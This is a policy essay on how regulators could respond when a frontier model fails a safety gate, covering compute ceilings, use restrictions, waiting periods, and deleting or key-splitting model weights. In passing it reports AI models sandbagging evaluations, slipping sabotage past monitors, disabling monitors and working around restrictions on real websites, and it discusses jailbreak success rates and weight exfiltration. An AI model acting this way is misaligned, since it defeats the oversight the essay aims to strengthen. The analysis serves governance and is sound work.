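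A regulator that lowers the ceiling to cancel drift assumes that the evaluators were right to allow 10^26 FLOP, and tries to preserve what they approved. It can also withdraw that approval by undoing the earlier step, much as doctors in a dose-finding trial return to a lower dose when too many patients have serious side effects. To decide whether a step back is warranted, the regulator can ask whether the evaluators would have allowed 10^26 FLOP had they known what M would be like.

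If M is safe enough to use but leaves no margin for a larger successor, the gate has worked as intended, and holding the compute ceiling at its current level is enough.

Suppose instead that M can break into widely used software, and that its developer cannot reliably prevent misuse. Restricting M is not enough, because under a hold every other developer may still train a 10^26 FLOP model, and some of those models will probably have the same ability. If the necessary safeguards already exist, the regulator could require them before any new run of this size. If nobody has them, the evaluators should not have allowed runs of 10^26 FLOP, and the ceiling should fall.

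If M fails because of misaligned behaviour, evaluators should give the same test to the 3×10^25 FLOP models that passed the previous gate. If those models switch off monitors too, the previous gate missed an existing fault, and the case for 10^26 no longer holds. If they behave well, the fault is new and may come from the larger scale or from something the developer changed, such as a flawed practice environment. A developer that can trace the fault to one environment has a good argument for a hold and a new training run at the same size.

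An inconclusive test is harder to handle. If M recognised that it was being tested, the older models may have done so too, and their good results would prove little, though nobody would have shown that they were dangerous. An immediate step back would penalise every developer for a weakness in the test, while an indefinite hold would leave a possibly mistaken ceiling in place. A reasonable compromise is to hold for a fixed period while evaluators retest the older models, and to step back if they can't restore the case for 10^26 in that time.

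How far the ceiling should fall depends on which earlier approvals are still valid. In M's plan, the only lower ceiling is 3×10^25. In a longer plan, evaluators would check the gates from highest to lowest until they found one whose evidence still held up after the new test.

Nobody may start a new training run above 3×10^25 FLOP, and a run that has already passed that figure has to stop. The developer could keep the unfinished weights for examination but not train them further. M stays as it was, and whether to withdraw it from users is a separate decision.

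The relief is also temporary. The cut from 10^26 to 3×10^25 is a little more than threefold, so at g = 6 new models under the lower ceiling would catch up with M in about eight months. If evaluators need longer than that to understand what went wrong, the ceiling has to keep falling while they work.

### The thresholds in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would set a much lower ceiling. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of what M used. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The draft is a plan for a halt that could last decades, not for a series of gates, but it has to deal with the same drift.

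The parties could change the thresholds during negotiations or after the agreement took effect. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, at first with only the United States and China as members. Scher and colleagues want changes to need the approval of only a few parties, so that they can respond quickly. They call their numbers best guesses and expect that such details might stay out of the treaty. They compare this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which leaves the details of nuclear inspections to arrangements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A regulator lowering the ceiling after a failed gate would need similar flexibility, because a cut that required a new treaty would probably come too late to stop the drift.

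Even so, the draft would also restrict research into better algorithms rather than rely on lowering the threshold to stop drift, because algorithms would keep improving if only compute were limited. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a run at their 10^24 FLOP limit would match a present-day run of 10^26 FLOP after about four years. At a sixfold rate, it would take about two and a half. The clusters that inspectors have to monitor would shrink just as quickly, until consumer computers became a concern.

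They also worry about sudden advances. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another advance of that size would take M's developer well past the threefold step that the gate had refused, and yearly cuts to the ceiling could not be scheduled in advance to account for it.

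Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. Such a restriction would be hard to justify after one failed gate. Dean and Larsen's milder way to slow g is to limit the share of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate, by a year. They don't expect a year to be enough and would use it to put a more durable agreement in place.

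### Models caught between the ceilings

Suppose a rival developer trained a model, N, with 6×10^25 FLOP while the ceiling was still 10^26. This was allowed at the time, but nobody could train N again after the step back lowered the ceiling below 6×10^25. N's developer has customers and has done nothing wrong.

This problem is larger in the institute's draft. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4×10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5×10^24, are both slightly above its prohibited level. Scher and colleagues would stop new training at that size but let people keep using existing AI. They argue for acting before anyone trains a dangerous model because controlling a model already in use would require far more intrusive measures.

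Evaluators should give N the test that M failed and let N stay in use if it passes, provided that the test is sound. M's failure is evidence that models of this size may be dangerous, so existing models shouldn't all stay in use automatically. But removing them all would be too harsh, because a compute ceiling is for making predictions about models that nobody can test yet, and evaluators can test N. Until they have a result, the regulator could allow N's existing uses but no new ones.

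Further training needs its own rule. If the ceiling counts every training operation, the developer could have trained N with another 4×10^25 FLOP before the step back, but cannot train it any further afterwards. Some further training might be necessary to repair a fault. A small allowance could cover such repairs, but even 1% of the original compute is enough for substantial gains in capability, so inspectors would have to check how the developer used the allowance.

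N's developer also gains an advantage from the step back. A newcomer limited to 3×10^25 FLOP can't build a model of N's size, although better algorithms will narrow the gap. The newcomer could also train on N's answers and get a more capable model than it could with its own compute alone. If the step back is meant to keep new models below N's level, the rules have to cover this distillation. If developers expect existing models to stay in use whatever happens, they will rush to train as close to the ceiling as they can before the next gate. Requiring every model above the new ceiling to pass the retest weakens that incentive.

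Lowering the ceiling does little to control models whose weights are already public. If M's developer had released its weights, the lower ceiling would prevent large new runs but would not remove M from anyone's computer. The institute's draft would limit the hardware available for unsupervised use by banning groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. But 16 H100s, at roughly 10^15 operations a second each, could reach the draft's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week. In a year they could perform about 5×10^23 operations, a tenth of what went into gpt-oss-120B, which is a lot of further training for a model that has already been pretrained.

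A step back is therefore much more useful if developers keep the weights of their newest models private. The regulator could forbid the release of any model trained at the highest ceiling until a model of that size has passed the next gate.

### Does a low ceiling store up a larger jump?

One objection to a low ceiling is that it only delays progress, which then arrives all at once. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, relays Anthropic's warning that companies under a pretraining limit could spend the wait finding better ways to train. They may also buy more chips, and when the limit ends they can use the new methods and chips together.

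The size of the jump depends on how the regulator treats drift. Suppose that the compute available for the largest runs would have grown fourfold over a year, as it has on average since 2010, and that g is 6. If the ceiling stays at 10^26 FLOP, new models still use better algorithms as researchers find them, and the largest possible run has only four times the compute of the largest permitted one. If the regulator cuts the ceiling to 1.7×10^25 FLOP to cancel the drift, capability stops rising gradually, but the gap becomes 24-fold, which makes the potential jump six times larger.

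OpenAI may have been through something like this by accident. According to gw, the company's stalled pretraining acted much like a two-year ceiling, and the steep fall in loss came when it used its accumulated research and computing together. This is suggestive but weak evidence, because the explanation is unproven and capability indices didn't jump with the loss, perhaps because post-training had kept raising capability throughout.

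Supporters of a stepped restart can reply that the ceiling need not return to the frontier in one step. With threefold steps, closing a 24-fold gap takes three gates. gw cites outside estimates of three to four months for the largest training runs, so the climb would take nine months to a year, not counting evaluation. Developers would reach the same capability after testing several models along the way. Limits on research compute would also mean that less progress accumulates before the restart.

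The reply works as long as the gates hold, but scale-dependent algorithms make each step less predictable. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a technique that makes small runs only 1.1 times as efficient makes much larger ones four times as efficient. Developers working under a low ceiling could collect many such techniques without seeing their full effect. If the ceiling then rose threefold, effective compute could rise by considerably more. The first steps up after a long period at a low ceiling should therefore be smaller than the steps developers took before that period.

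Gates offer no protection if the agreement behind them collapses. Scher and colleagues recognise that a country with its AI chips intact could break out quickly, whereas rebuilding the chips and their supply chain from nothing might take a decade or more. They would still keep the chips so that people can go on using existing models. A regulator who lowers the ceiling after M fails accepts a smaller version of the same risk, because a developer could gain more by ignoring the lower ceiling with each month it stays in place.

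## Restricting the model that failed

Neither a hold nor a step back changes M itself. If M failed because it can break into widely used software or because it switches off its monitors, that danger already exists on the day of the result, and limits on future training do not reduce it.

Keeping M off the market would not stop its developer, which may be its most important user, from using it to help build the successor that the gate was meant to delay. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though code volume probably overstates the gain in research. METR has also found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

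Forethought's research note *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) explains why this is dangerous. Suppose a company halves the compute it needs for a given result every 12 months. If AI triples the pace, the company halves it every four months, and a year brings an eightfold gain instead of a twofold one. Forethought wanted companies to treat a doubling of the pace as an early warning, and to pause unless they had strong protections. METR's figure is close to that threshold, although Forethought measures from the pace of 2020 to 2023. The note also warns that a misaligned model could "poison" the development process so that future models are misaligned too. Closing M to customers doesn't protect against that, so a regulator should restrict internal use first.

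### From tool limits to withdrawal

In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) described an early set of possible restrictions, drawing on how cybersecurity teams respond to incidents. They considered models already in public use that turn out to be more dangerous than the developer thought. The developer could limit who can use the model, how often, for what purposes and with which features, or could shut it down. They advised developers to agree with customers in advance that such corrections are allowed.

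A failed gate calls for one addition, a ban on using the model in AI research. The restrictions then run roughly from mildest to strictest:

| Restriction | What it means for M | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and network limits | M runs without internet access, or only inside an isolated environment | M can still give its users dangerous information |
| Vetted users only | Only named organisations or staff may use M | A vetted user can misuse M or lose control of an account |
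| Barred uses | M or its filters refuse certain requests, such as writing attack code | Users can disguise what they are asking for |
| No use in AI research | The developer's staff may not use M to build other models | M can still serve customers |
| Full withdrawal | Nobody runs M except evaluators, and an older model takes its place | The weights still exist, and someone could steal them |

How strict each restriction feels depends on how the company uses M. A ban on AI research is a minor limit if M is mainly a product, but a severe one if M writes most of the company's code. A regulator can also combine restrictions, for instance by letting customers keep using M for ordinary office work while barring its use for hacking and AI research.

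Full withdrawal disrupts customers who have built products on M. Replacing M with an older model reduces the disruption, and Anthropic's safety policy once prescribed this kind of swap. The developer's models at 3×10^25 FLOP are the natural candidates because they passed the previous gate, but evaluators should retest them first in case they share M's fault.

### What the companies restricted in 2026

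According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger cyber safeguards. Until then, it gave access only to a few partners who were using the models to defend computer systems, because the models were skilled at hacking. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April, could find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in networks believed to be highly secure, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

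The restriction therefore lasted about four months and limited both who could use the models and for what. Amodei wrote that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. The restriction gave defenders limited time to repair their software. Constantin reports that by October, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. A restriction on M would give defenders a similar head start, and the length of that head start would depend mostly on how far behind M's rivals were.

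OpenAI first restricted Astra inside the company. It paused some of the work in August, limited the model's network and tool access, and strengthened the encryption of its weights, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI announced these measures before it knew whether Astra had reached the threshold. A gate should also trigger restrictions when a result is inconclusive, at least where the possible harm is serious.

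On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating and set out the terms of release. By then, the company had restarted the large reinforcement learning run it had been holding back. It released the model on 3 September to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The release came less than four weeks after the first warning.

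OpenAI released Astra to the public with its most dangerous abilities restricted. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that at launch, customers could ask for defensive work such as secure code review, but OpenAI blocked them from creating exploits. Only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra refuses more kinds of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. A monitoring system also checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may then be able to review the action and continue, but for developers using Astra through OpenAI's programming interface, the task ends.

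Much of this depends on Astra refusing when it should. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% matter because an attacker can try again. If ten attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%

This shows why enforcing a ban on a use takes more than the model's own refusals. It does not estimate how often attackers succeed, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also has filters and account checks.

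Monitoring can fail too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. Astra broke security restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, so these results reflect its capabilities under instruction more than its usual behaviour. If M had failed for misaligned behaviour, however, they would be a good reason to prefer limits that work whatever M is thinking, such as having no network connection.

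Before OpenAI made Astra widely available to its staff as a coding agent, Astra had to pass alignment evaluations and then go through a period of restricted internal use. This is a useful template for a gate because a company can find problems while only a few people are using the system. But OpenAI judged the results itself, as it did for the public release.

In October, Anthropic made a simpler change by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reports that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Suspending access is the mildest kind of restriction in the table, but it applied to every evaluation and did not depend on Claude following an instruction. It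 also makes some tests less realistic. If evaluators have to replace real websites with imitations, M may recognise the next test more easily.

*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by the end of November, Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. The Straits Times adds that Anthropic had pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model. The pause on releases ends when the filters are good enough, which suits a failed gate better than a fixed date would, but someone other than the developer would need to decide whether the filters are good enough.

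### How long a new model should wait before building the next

Anthropic's 14-day wait begins when the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, staff may not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. They may still use it for safety and security work, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about Amodei's essay. Amodei calls the wait an experiment that may grow longer, and suggests 60 to 90 days for a legal rule. Lifland and colleagues suggest nine months, which is also a best guess. They want to slow the handover of AI research to AI and delay the point at which models can sabotage that research or align their successors to themselves.

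The difference between these rules is larger than it may appear. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms become six times as efficient, effective compute at the frontier grows 24-fold. A wait of w years then keeps the models used in research behind the newest ones by a factor of

24^w

This comes to only about 1.13 for 14 days, between 1.7 and 2.2 for Amodei's 60 to 90 days, and about 11 for nine months.

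If a company finished a new model every four months, Anthropic's rule would let its researchers use the newest model for nearly nine tenths of the time before the next one arrived. Under a nine-month rule, they would be using a model two or three generations old.

A 14-day wait is therefore too short to slow research much. Amodei argues that even a limited delay prevents a new model from starting work on the next generation immediately. The wait also gives the company two weeks to test the model before letting it touch research code. Testing could catch obvious faults, though OpenAI found some failures in its long-running model only after staff had begun using it. A nine-month wait gives such faults more time to appear, but a company would lose much of the benefit of its own progress and have a strong incentive to classify research as something else.

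Both rules need a definition of when training ends, because companies keep improving models after the main run. If every small update restarted the waiting period, staff might never be allowed to use a model that was being maintained. If updates didn't count, a company could declare M finished early and do the important training during the wait. A workable rule might restart the waiting period only after an update that substantially improved M's capabilities, with outside evaluators checking the measurement.

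A more basic problem is that waiting does not fix M's fault. Under Anthropic's rule, M could begin work on its successor on the fifteenth day with the fault still there. Waiting periods make sense for models that have passed their evaluations, but a failed model should stay out of capabilities research until evaluators have cleared it.

The exemption for safety work should also depend on why M failed. If M failed because customers could use it to attack software, a screened safety team could probably use it without much danger. But if it failed because it disabled its monitor, asking it to write better monitors would be reckless. Researchers would still need to run M to study the fault, but they could do so without letting it help design the safeguards.

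Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, wants Amodei's waiting period to include public release, so that no company could use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. Without this rule, he expects the gap between internal and public models to grow, because releasing a model takes work and a company may gain more by putting that effort into the next model. He also argues that monitoring too weak to catch customers misusing a model is too weak to catch a model tampering with its successor's training data.

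That last argument is strong for misaligned behaviour but weaker for misuse. A model can be too dangerous for the public but less dangerous in the laboratory, because strangers might use it to build cyberattacks while a few screened employees used it safely. Patel's rule would also give M's developer a reason to release M quickly, since the 90 days would start only on release. Patel allows companies time to build safeguards first, and accepts that public models might refuse to do frontier AI research. The incentive to release M quickly disappears if the gate forbids M's release. The 90 days then cannot start until evaluators have cleared M, and the developer can't use M to build a successor in the meantime.

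### The EU's power to withdraw a model

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the market, withdraw the model or recall it. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a risk after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU. It may begin with a structured dialogue, and if the provider offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding.

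A provider that ignores such a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion. A company might still consider that worth paying if it expected M to give it a lasting lead.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, and there appears to be no public record of it restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model under Article 93. It is hard to judge from the text alone how quickly the Commission would act or whether a provider would challenge the decision in court.

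Article 93 has two important gaps when a model fails a gate. First, it is discretionary, so M stays on sale if the Commission does nothing. Second, restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern the supply of a model to others. They do not obviously cover a developer's use of M in its own research, especially outside Europe. A provider could stop supplying M to all European customers and keep using it in the United States to build M's successor. The Act excludes research and development on a model before it goes on the market, although its recitals state that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

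The US government can also restrict access to a model. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns. The order did not depend on a published test, so Anthropic could not have known beforehand what would trigger or end it. A gate's default should specify both conditions in advance.

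Amodei has called for a broader American power, modelled on aircraft regulation, to have the release of models that miss high safety standards "blocked or reversed". Parekh reports that under Amodei's November proposal, government or licensed outside testers could block internal training as well as releases. That would come closer to what M's case requires than Article 93 does, but a regulator would still need an explicit power over the use of M in research that does not involve training M itself.

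### Why nobody can recall open weights

All these restrictions assume that the developer controls the computers M runs on. If it has published M's weights, anyone who downloaded them can run M on their own hardware without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can train M further to remove its refusals. O'Brien, Ee and Williams therefore limited their proposals to models that the developer offers through an interface it controls.

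A regulator could order websites to take the files down and forbid companies to use them. This would reduce casual use, and large cloud providers would probably comply. It would do much less to stop the people the gate was meant to guard against. Amodei, quoted in The AI Daily Brief, made a related argument about Chinese open models. He said that banning American businesses from using them would not address the risks because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A recall of M would have the same limitation, and copies abroad would be even harder to reach.

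This is another reason to keep M's weights private at least until M passes the gate. If the developer releases them during the evaluation, the result can affect future training but can no longer restrict M. Offering M through an interface first is safer because the developer can still limit its uses or withdraw it if the evaluators find a problem.

Even passing the gate should not automatically permit an open release. M may pass because its filters work well, but those filters are not part of the weights. Evaluators would have to test M as an attacker could use it, with its refusals trained away and good tools attached. They would also need a safety margin for later improvements. That margin might have to be large, since Heim and Koessler give a range for post-training gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times the training compute.

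This would burden developers who publish their weights more than those who sell access. The AI Daily Brief reports that critics of restrictions on open models see concentrated power as the greater danger and dispute Amodei's claim that open weights don't necessarily help defenders more than attackers. Outside researchers are also worse off when they can study a model only on its developer's terms. A gate could reduce these drawbacks by giving independent researchers secure access to M and by allowing developers to publish older models whose risks are better understood. It could not offer a trial period for open weights, because copies can't be recalled once the weights are published.

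## Deleting or sealing the weights

Withdrawing M from users leaves the weights on the developer's servers, where someone could steal them or the developer could put them back into service. Destroying every copy would end both risks. Sealing the weights, so that no single party can run M, reduces both risks and keeps M available for study.

### What deletion removes and what it leaves

Once every copy of M is deleted, nobody can steal it, misuse it or quietly return it to service after public attention has moved on. The developer's own researchers can't use it either. Unlike the restrictions on M's use, this protection doesn't depend on filters, account checks or M's refusals.

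But the developer still has nearly everything it used to make M, including the training data, the training code and settings, and staff who remember which experiments failed. It may also have checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training in case a run crashes. With a checkpoint from 95% of the way through M's run, the developer could make something very close to M by repeating only the last 5% of the computing. Models that the developer or its rivals trained on M's answers may also have some of M's abilities.

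Suppose M's training run cost $500 million in compute. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model of the same capability will cost

$500 million ÷ 6 ≈ $83 million

a year later, about $14 million after two years and about $2.3 million after three. Deletion therefore buys time, and how much depends on whom the regulator is worried about. A group that could raise $10 million would have to wait a little over two years, assuming it also had the chips and the know-how. M's developer could afford to start again the next day.

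A hold would not stop the developer from repeating M's run, because that run was within the ceiling of 10^26 FLOP. A regulator that orders deletion also has to forbid the developer from repeating the run, at least until it has dealt with whatever made M fail.

Repeating the training would produce a different model, because training involves random choices and the developer would probably use newer methods. That model might lack M's fault or have a different one. Deleting M's weights therefore permanently destroys the best evidence about its faults, and protects against its capabilities only temporarily.

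### The clause that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) included deletion as a last resort. The policy linked levels of capability to security and deployment standards, the next of which was ASL-3. If a model needed ASL-3 protections that Anthropic could not put in place immediately, the company would first look for an interim measure that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If that was impossible, the next step depended on which protection was missing. Without adequate deployment safeguards, Anthropic would replace the model with a less capable one until it could meet the standard. Without adequate security, the policy stated, "we will delete model weights".

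Deletion therefore addressed one problem, the inability to prevent theft. Anthropic could have kept a model that was too dangerous for customers, as long as it could keep the weights secure. Under the same section, Anthropic would also pause the training of any model that matched the first in effective compute until the security standard was in place.

The clause had several weaknesses. ASL-3 security did not require protection against state hackers who specifically targeted Anthropic or against sophisticated insiders, so the company could meet the standard and keep weights that a determined government might steal. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether an interim measure was good enough. No outsider could trigger deletion, and the clause had no deadline. Anthropic expected to need such steps only rarely.

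Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has no deletion clause. It was still the current version when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. The company rewrote the whole policy in February and now publishes reports every three to six months on the risks of its models and whether the models' benefits justify those risks.

Anthropic's current policy promises to delay developing and deploying models that could automate the company's own research or dramatically speed up AI progress, but the promises depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the relevant competitors can already make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.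 It would also "strongly consider" a pause in other cases. None of these promises covers what happens to existing weights that the company can't secure.

Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. This is a serious argument against a developer pausing on its own, but a weaker one against deleting weights that are likely to be stolen, because a theft may give M to people who could not have trained it, whatever Anthropic's competitors do. The argument is somewhat stronger if a competitor's equally capable weights are just as easy to steal.

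### Orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to destroy models because the companies had obtained the training data unlawfully. The orders did not depend on the models being dangerous, but they are still useful precedents because they show how a regulator has gone about making a company destroy a model it built.

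An early example is the FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm accused of misrepresenting how it would use information from a Facebook app. According to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*, the order covered algorithms and equations as well as the data.

The FTC's order against Everalbum, finalised in 2021, was more detailed. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and had used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts, and 90 days to delete any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information. The company could keep material it needed as evidence in a lawsuit, but had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why.

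Everalbum had to confirm the deletion to the FTC in written statements sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC could demand further sworn reports and records, and interview staff who agreed to talk. The order did not require an outside expert to examine the company's computers.

After a privacy group asked, the FTC promised to publish Everalbum's compliance report with confidential details removed. World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* quotes the promise. In its response to the deletion requirement, Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, said in one sentence that it had submitted its sworn statements on time, confirming that it had deleted what the order covered. The company didn't identify the models there or explain how it found and destroyed the copies, though it may have done so in the sworn statements. The law firm Mintz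 concludes from the report that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms. That is probably true, but the public evidence for it is the company's own statement.

If Paravision's report is accurate, the company complied with the deletion order and still remained a leader in face recognition. It wrote that its current technology ranked among the best in the world and that it had not trained this technology on anything collected through the Ever app.

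Later orders used similar terms. A 2022 order required WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy models built with children's personal information and swear that they had done so, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022). Mintz lists further settlements with the education company Edmodo and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

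Deletion can come long after a company obtains the training data. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that the dating site OkCupid gave the photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. The FTC settled with OkCupid and its parent company in March 2026, without accusing Clarifai of wrongdoing. In April, Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos, and told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models trained on them. Clarifai did not disclose how long it had used those models, and nobody outside the company knows whether models derived from them survive elsewhere.

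*Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024) argues that such orders deter companies better than the relatively small fines they might otherwise face, because companies can lose a vital asset. M's developer would lose a $500 million model. But that threat could also discourage the developer from reporting problems, which matters more for a gate than for a privacy rule because the regulator needs the developer's help to find the fault.

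A regulator would also have to decide which other models to delete. "In whole or in part" is a sensible test for models built from M's weights or trained heavily on its output. But if the developer's staff used M to write code, it might also cover nearly everything the company has made since. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) raised a similar question about how far the Everalbum order extended to derived models. A narrower rule could require deletion of M's checkpoints, modified versions of M and models trained mainly on its output, and require testing for other models made with M's help.

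### Proving that no copy survives

The FTC's method fits its purpose better than it would fit a failed gate. An order meant to stop a company from profiting still largely works if a forgotten backup survives, because a backup that nobody uses earns nothing. After a failed gate, though, someone could steal a forgotten backup of M years later. Perjury penalties deter lying, but an honest employee can swear that every copy is gone and be wrong.

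Perez (2026) warns in *The Law of Stop*, a study of the legal power to halt AI systems, that stopping an AI system at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere. Deleting M's weights has the same weakness if a single copy survives, and weights are easy to copy and move compared with the effort needed to produce them. If M has a trillion parameters at two bytes each, its weights take up two terabytes. They fit on a portable drive, and an ordinary one-gigabit connection can transfer them in about four and a half hours.

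The developer may also have many legitimate copies of the weights. If it serves customers from several data centres, it needs a copy in each, and it may have backups, compressed versions and copies at cloud providers. An inspector can confirm that a particular drive is blank, but it is much harder to establish that no copies remain elsewhere.

Several methods provide partial proof. The simplest is for the developer to keep a list, from the start of training, of every copy of M and everyone with access to it. After the failure, inspectors check that each copy on the list is gone. The list is more convincing if the network limits how much data can leave. If a closed training cluster can send out only 10 gigabytes a day, leaking M's two terabytes that way would take 200 days. Someone could still carry out a drive, so the building needs checks as well.

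The developer can also encrypt every stored copy and then destroy the key. This makes all the encrypted copies unreadable at once, including any that the inventory missed. Tamper-resistant hardware can hold the key, erase it, and produce a signed record of the erasure. But chips need the decrypted weights to run M, so anyone with enough access while M was running could have made a readable copy.

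Cryptographers have devised proofs of secure erasure. The inspector sends a machine enough random data to fill its memory, then asks it questions that it can answer only if it has stored all of that data. If the answers are correct and the inspector knows how much memory the machine has, the machine has no room left for the weights. Destroying the drives is cruder but easier to understand. Both methods cover only the machines that the developer shows to the inspector.

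Together, these measures would make it difficult for a developer to hide a copy, and hiding one would require several employees to keep the secret. They would not prove that no copy exists. Most of them have to begin before M fails, because nobody can reconstruct a reliable inventory afterwards. Evaluators should therefore require the inventory and encrypted storage as a condition of entering the gate.

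### Splitting the key

Sealing begins much like deletion. The developer encrypts one copy of M and destroys all the others, but different parties each keep a piece of the key. Unlocking M might require any three of five parties to agree.

The usual method is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It relies on the fact that three points determine a quadratic curve and two do not. To split a key k, a computer picks two random numbers, a and b, and calculates

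f(x) = k + ax + bx² (mod p)

where p is a prime number larger than the key, and "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. The five parties receive f(1), f(2), f(3), f(4) and f(5).

In a toy example with k = 7, a = 3, b = 2 and p = 31, the five shares are 12, 21, 3, 20 and 10. The first three parties can recover the key by calculating 3×12 − 3×21 + 3 = −24, which is 7 mod 31. Any other three can do the same with different multipliers. Two parties together learn nothing about the key, because every possible key from 0 to 30 fits their shares equally well, and real keys are far too large to guess.

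The five parties might be the developer, the national regulator, an independent evaluator, a court and a regulator in another country. M can still be recovered if two of them lose their shares, and any three can keep it locked by refusing to cooperate. The developer needs at least two other parties to unlock M, but the other four could unlock it for research even if the developer objected.

This arrangement is much safer than a single key holder if the parties are independent. If each has a 5% chance of losing its share to a thief, the chance that thieves obtain at least three shares is about 0.12%. That figure holds only if the thefts are unrelated, but one capable intelligence service might attack all five parties. A government could also order every party within its borders to hand over its share. At least three shares should therefore be outside the control of any one government, which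 is hard to arrange when most of the institutions involved are in the United States.

Companies already use a weaker form of shared control. Anthropic (2026) described plans to replace standing access to model weights with temporary access approved by another employee. These non-binding plans date from October 2024 and were still on its policy page in 2026. Such controls make theft by one insider harder, but everyone involved works for the same company, and its management can change the rules.

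Splitting the key protects only the sealed copy of the weights. If the developer has kept another copy, the key holders can't prevent its use, so sealing, like deletion, requires verifying that no other copies exist. The developer also shouldn't generate the key on its own equipment, where it could keep a duplicate. The parties could generate it together in hardware they have all inspected.

Unlocking M creates another risk, because whoever controls the computer can copy the decrypted weights once three parties have put the key together. M should run only on an isolated machine inside a secure facility, and the parties should erase the machine and create a new key afterwards. They would also need to agree in advance on valid reasons to unlock M, such as an approved study of its fault. Otherwise the developer might lobby two other key holders to put M back on sale.

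### Whether to keep the weights

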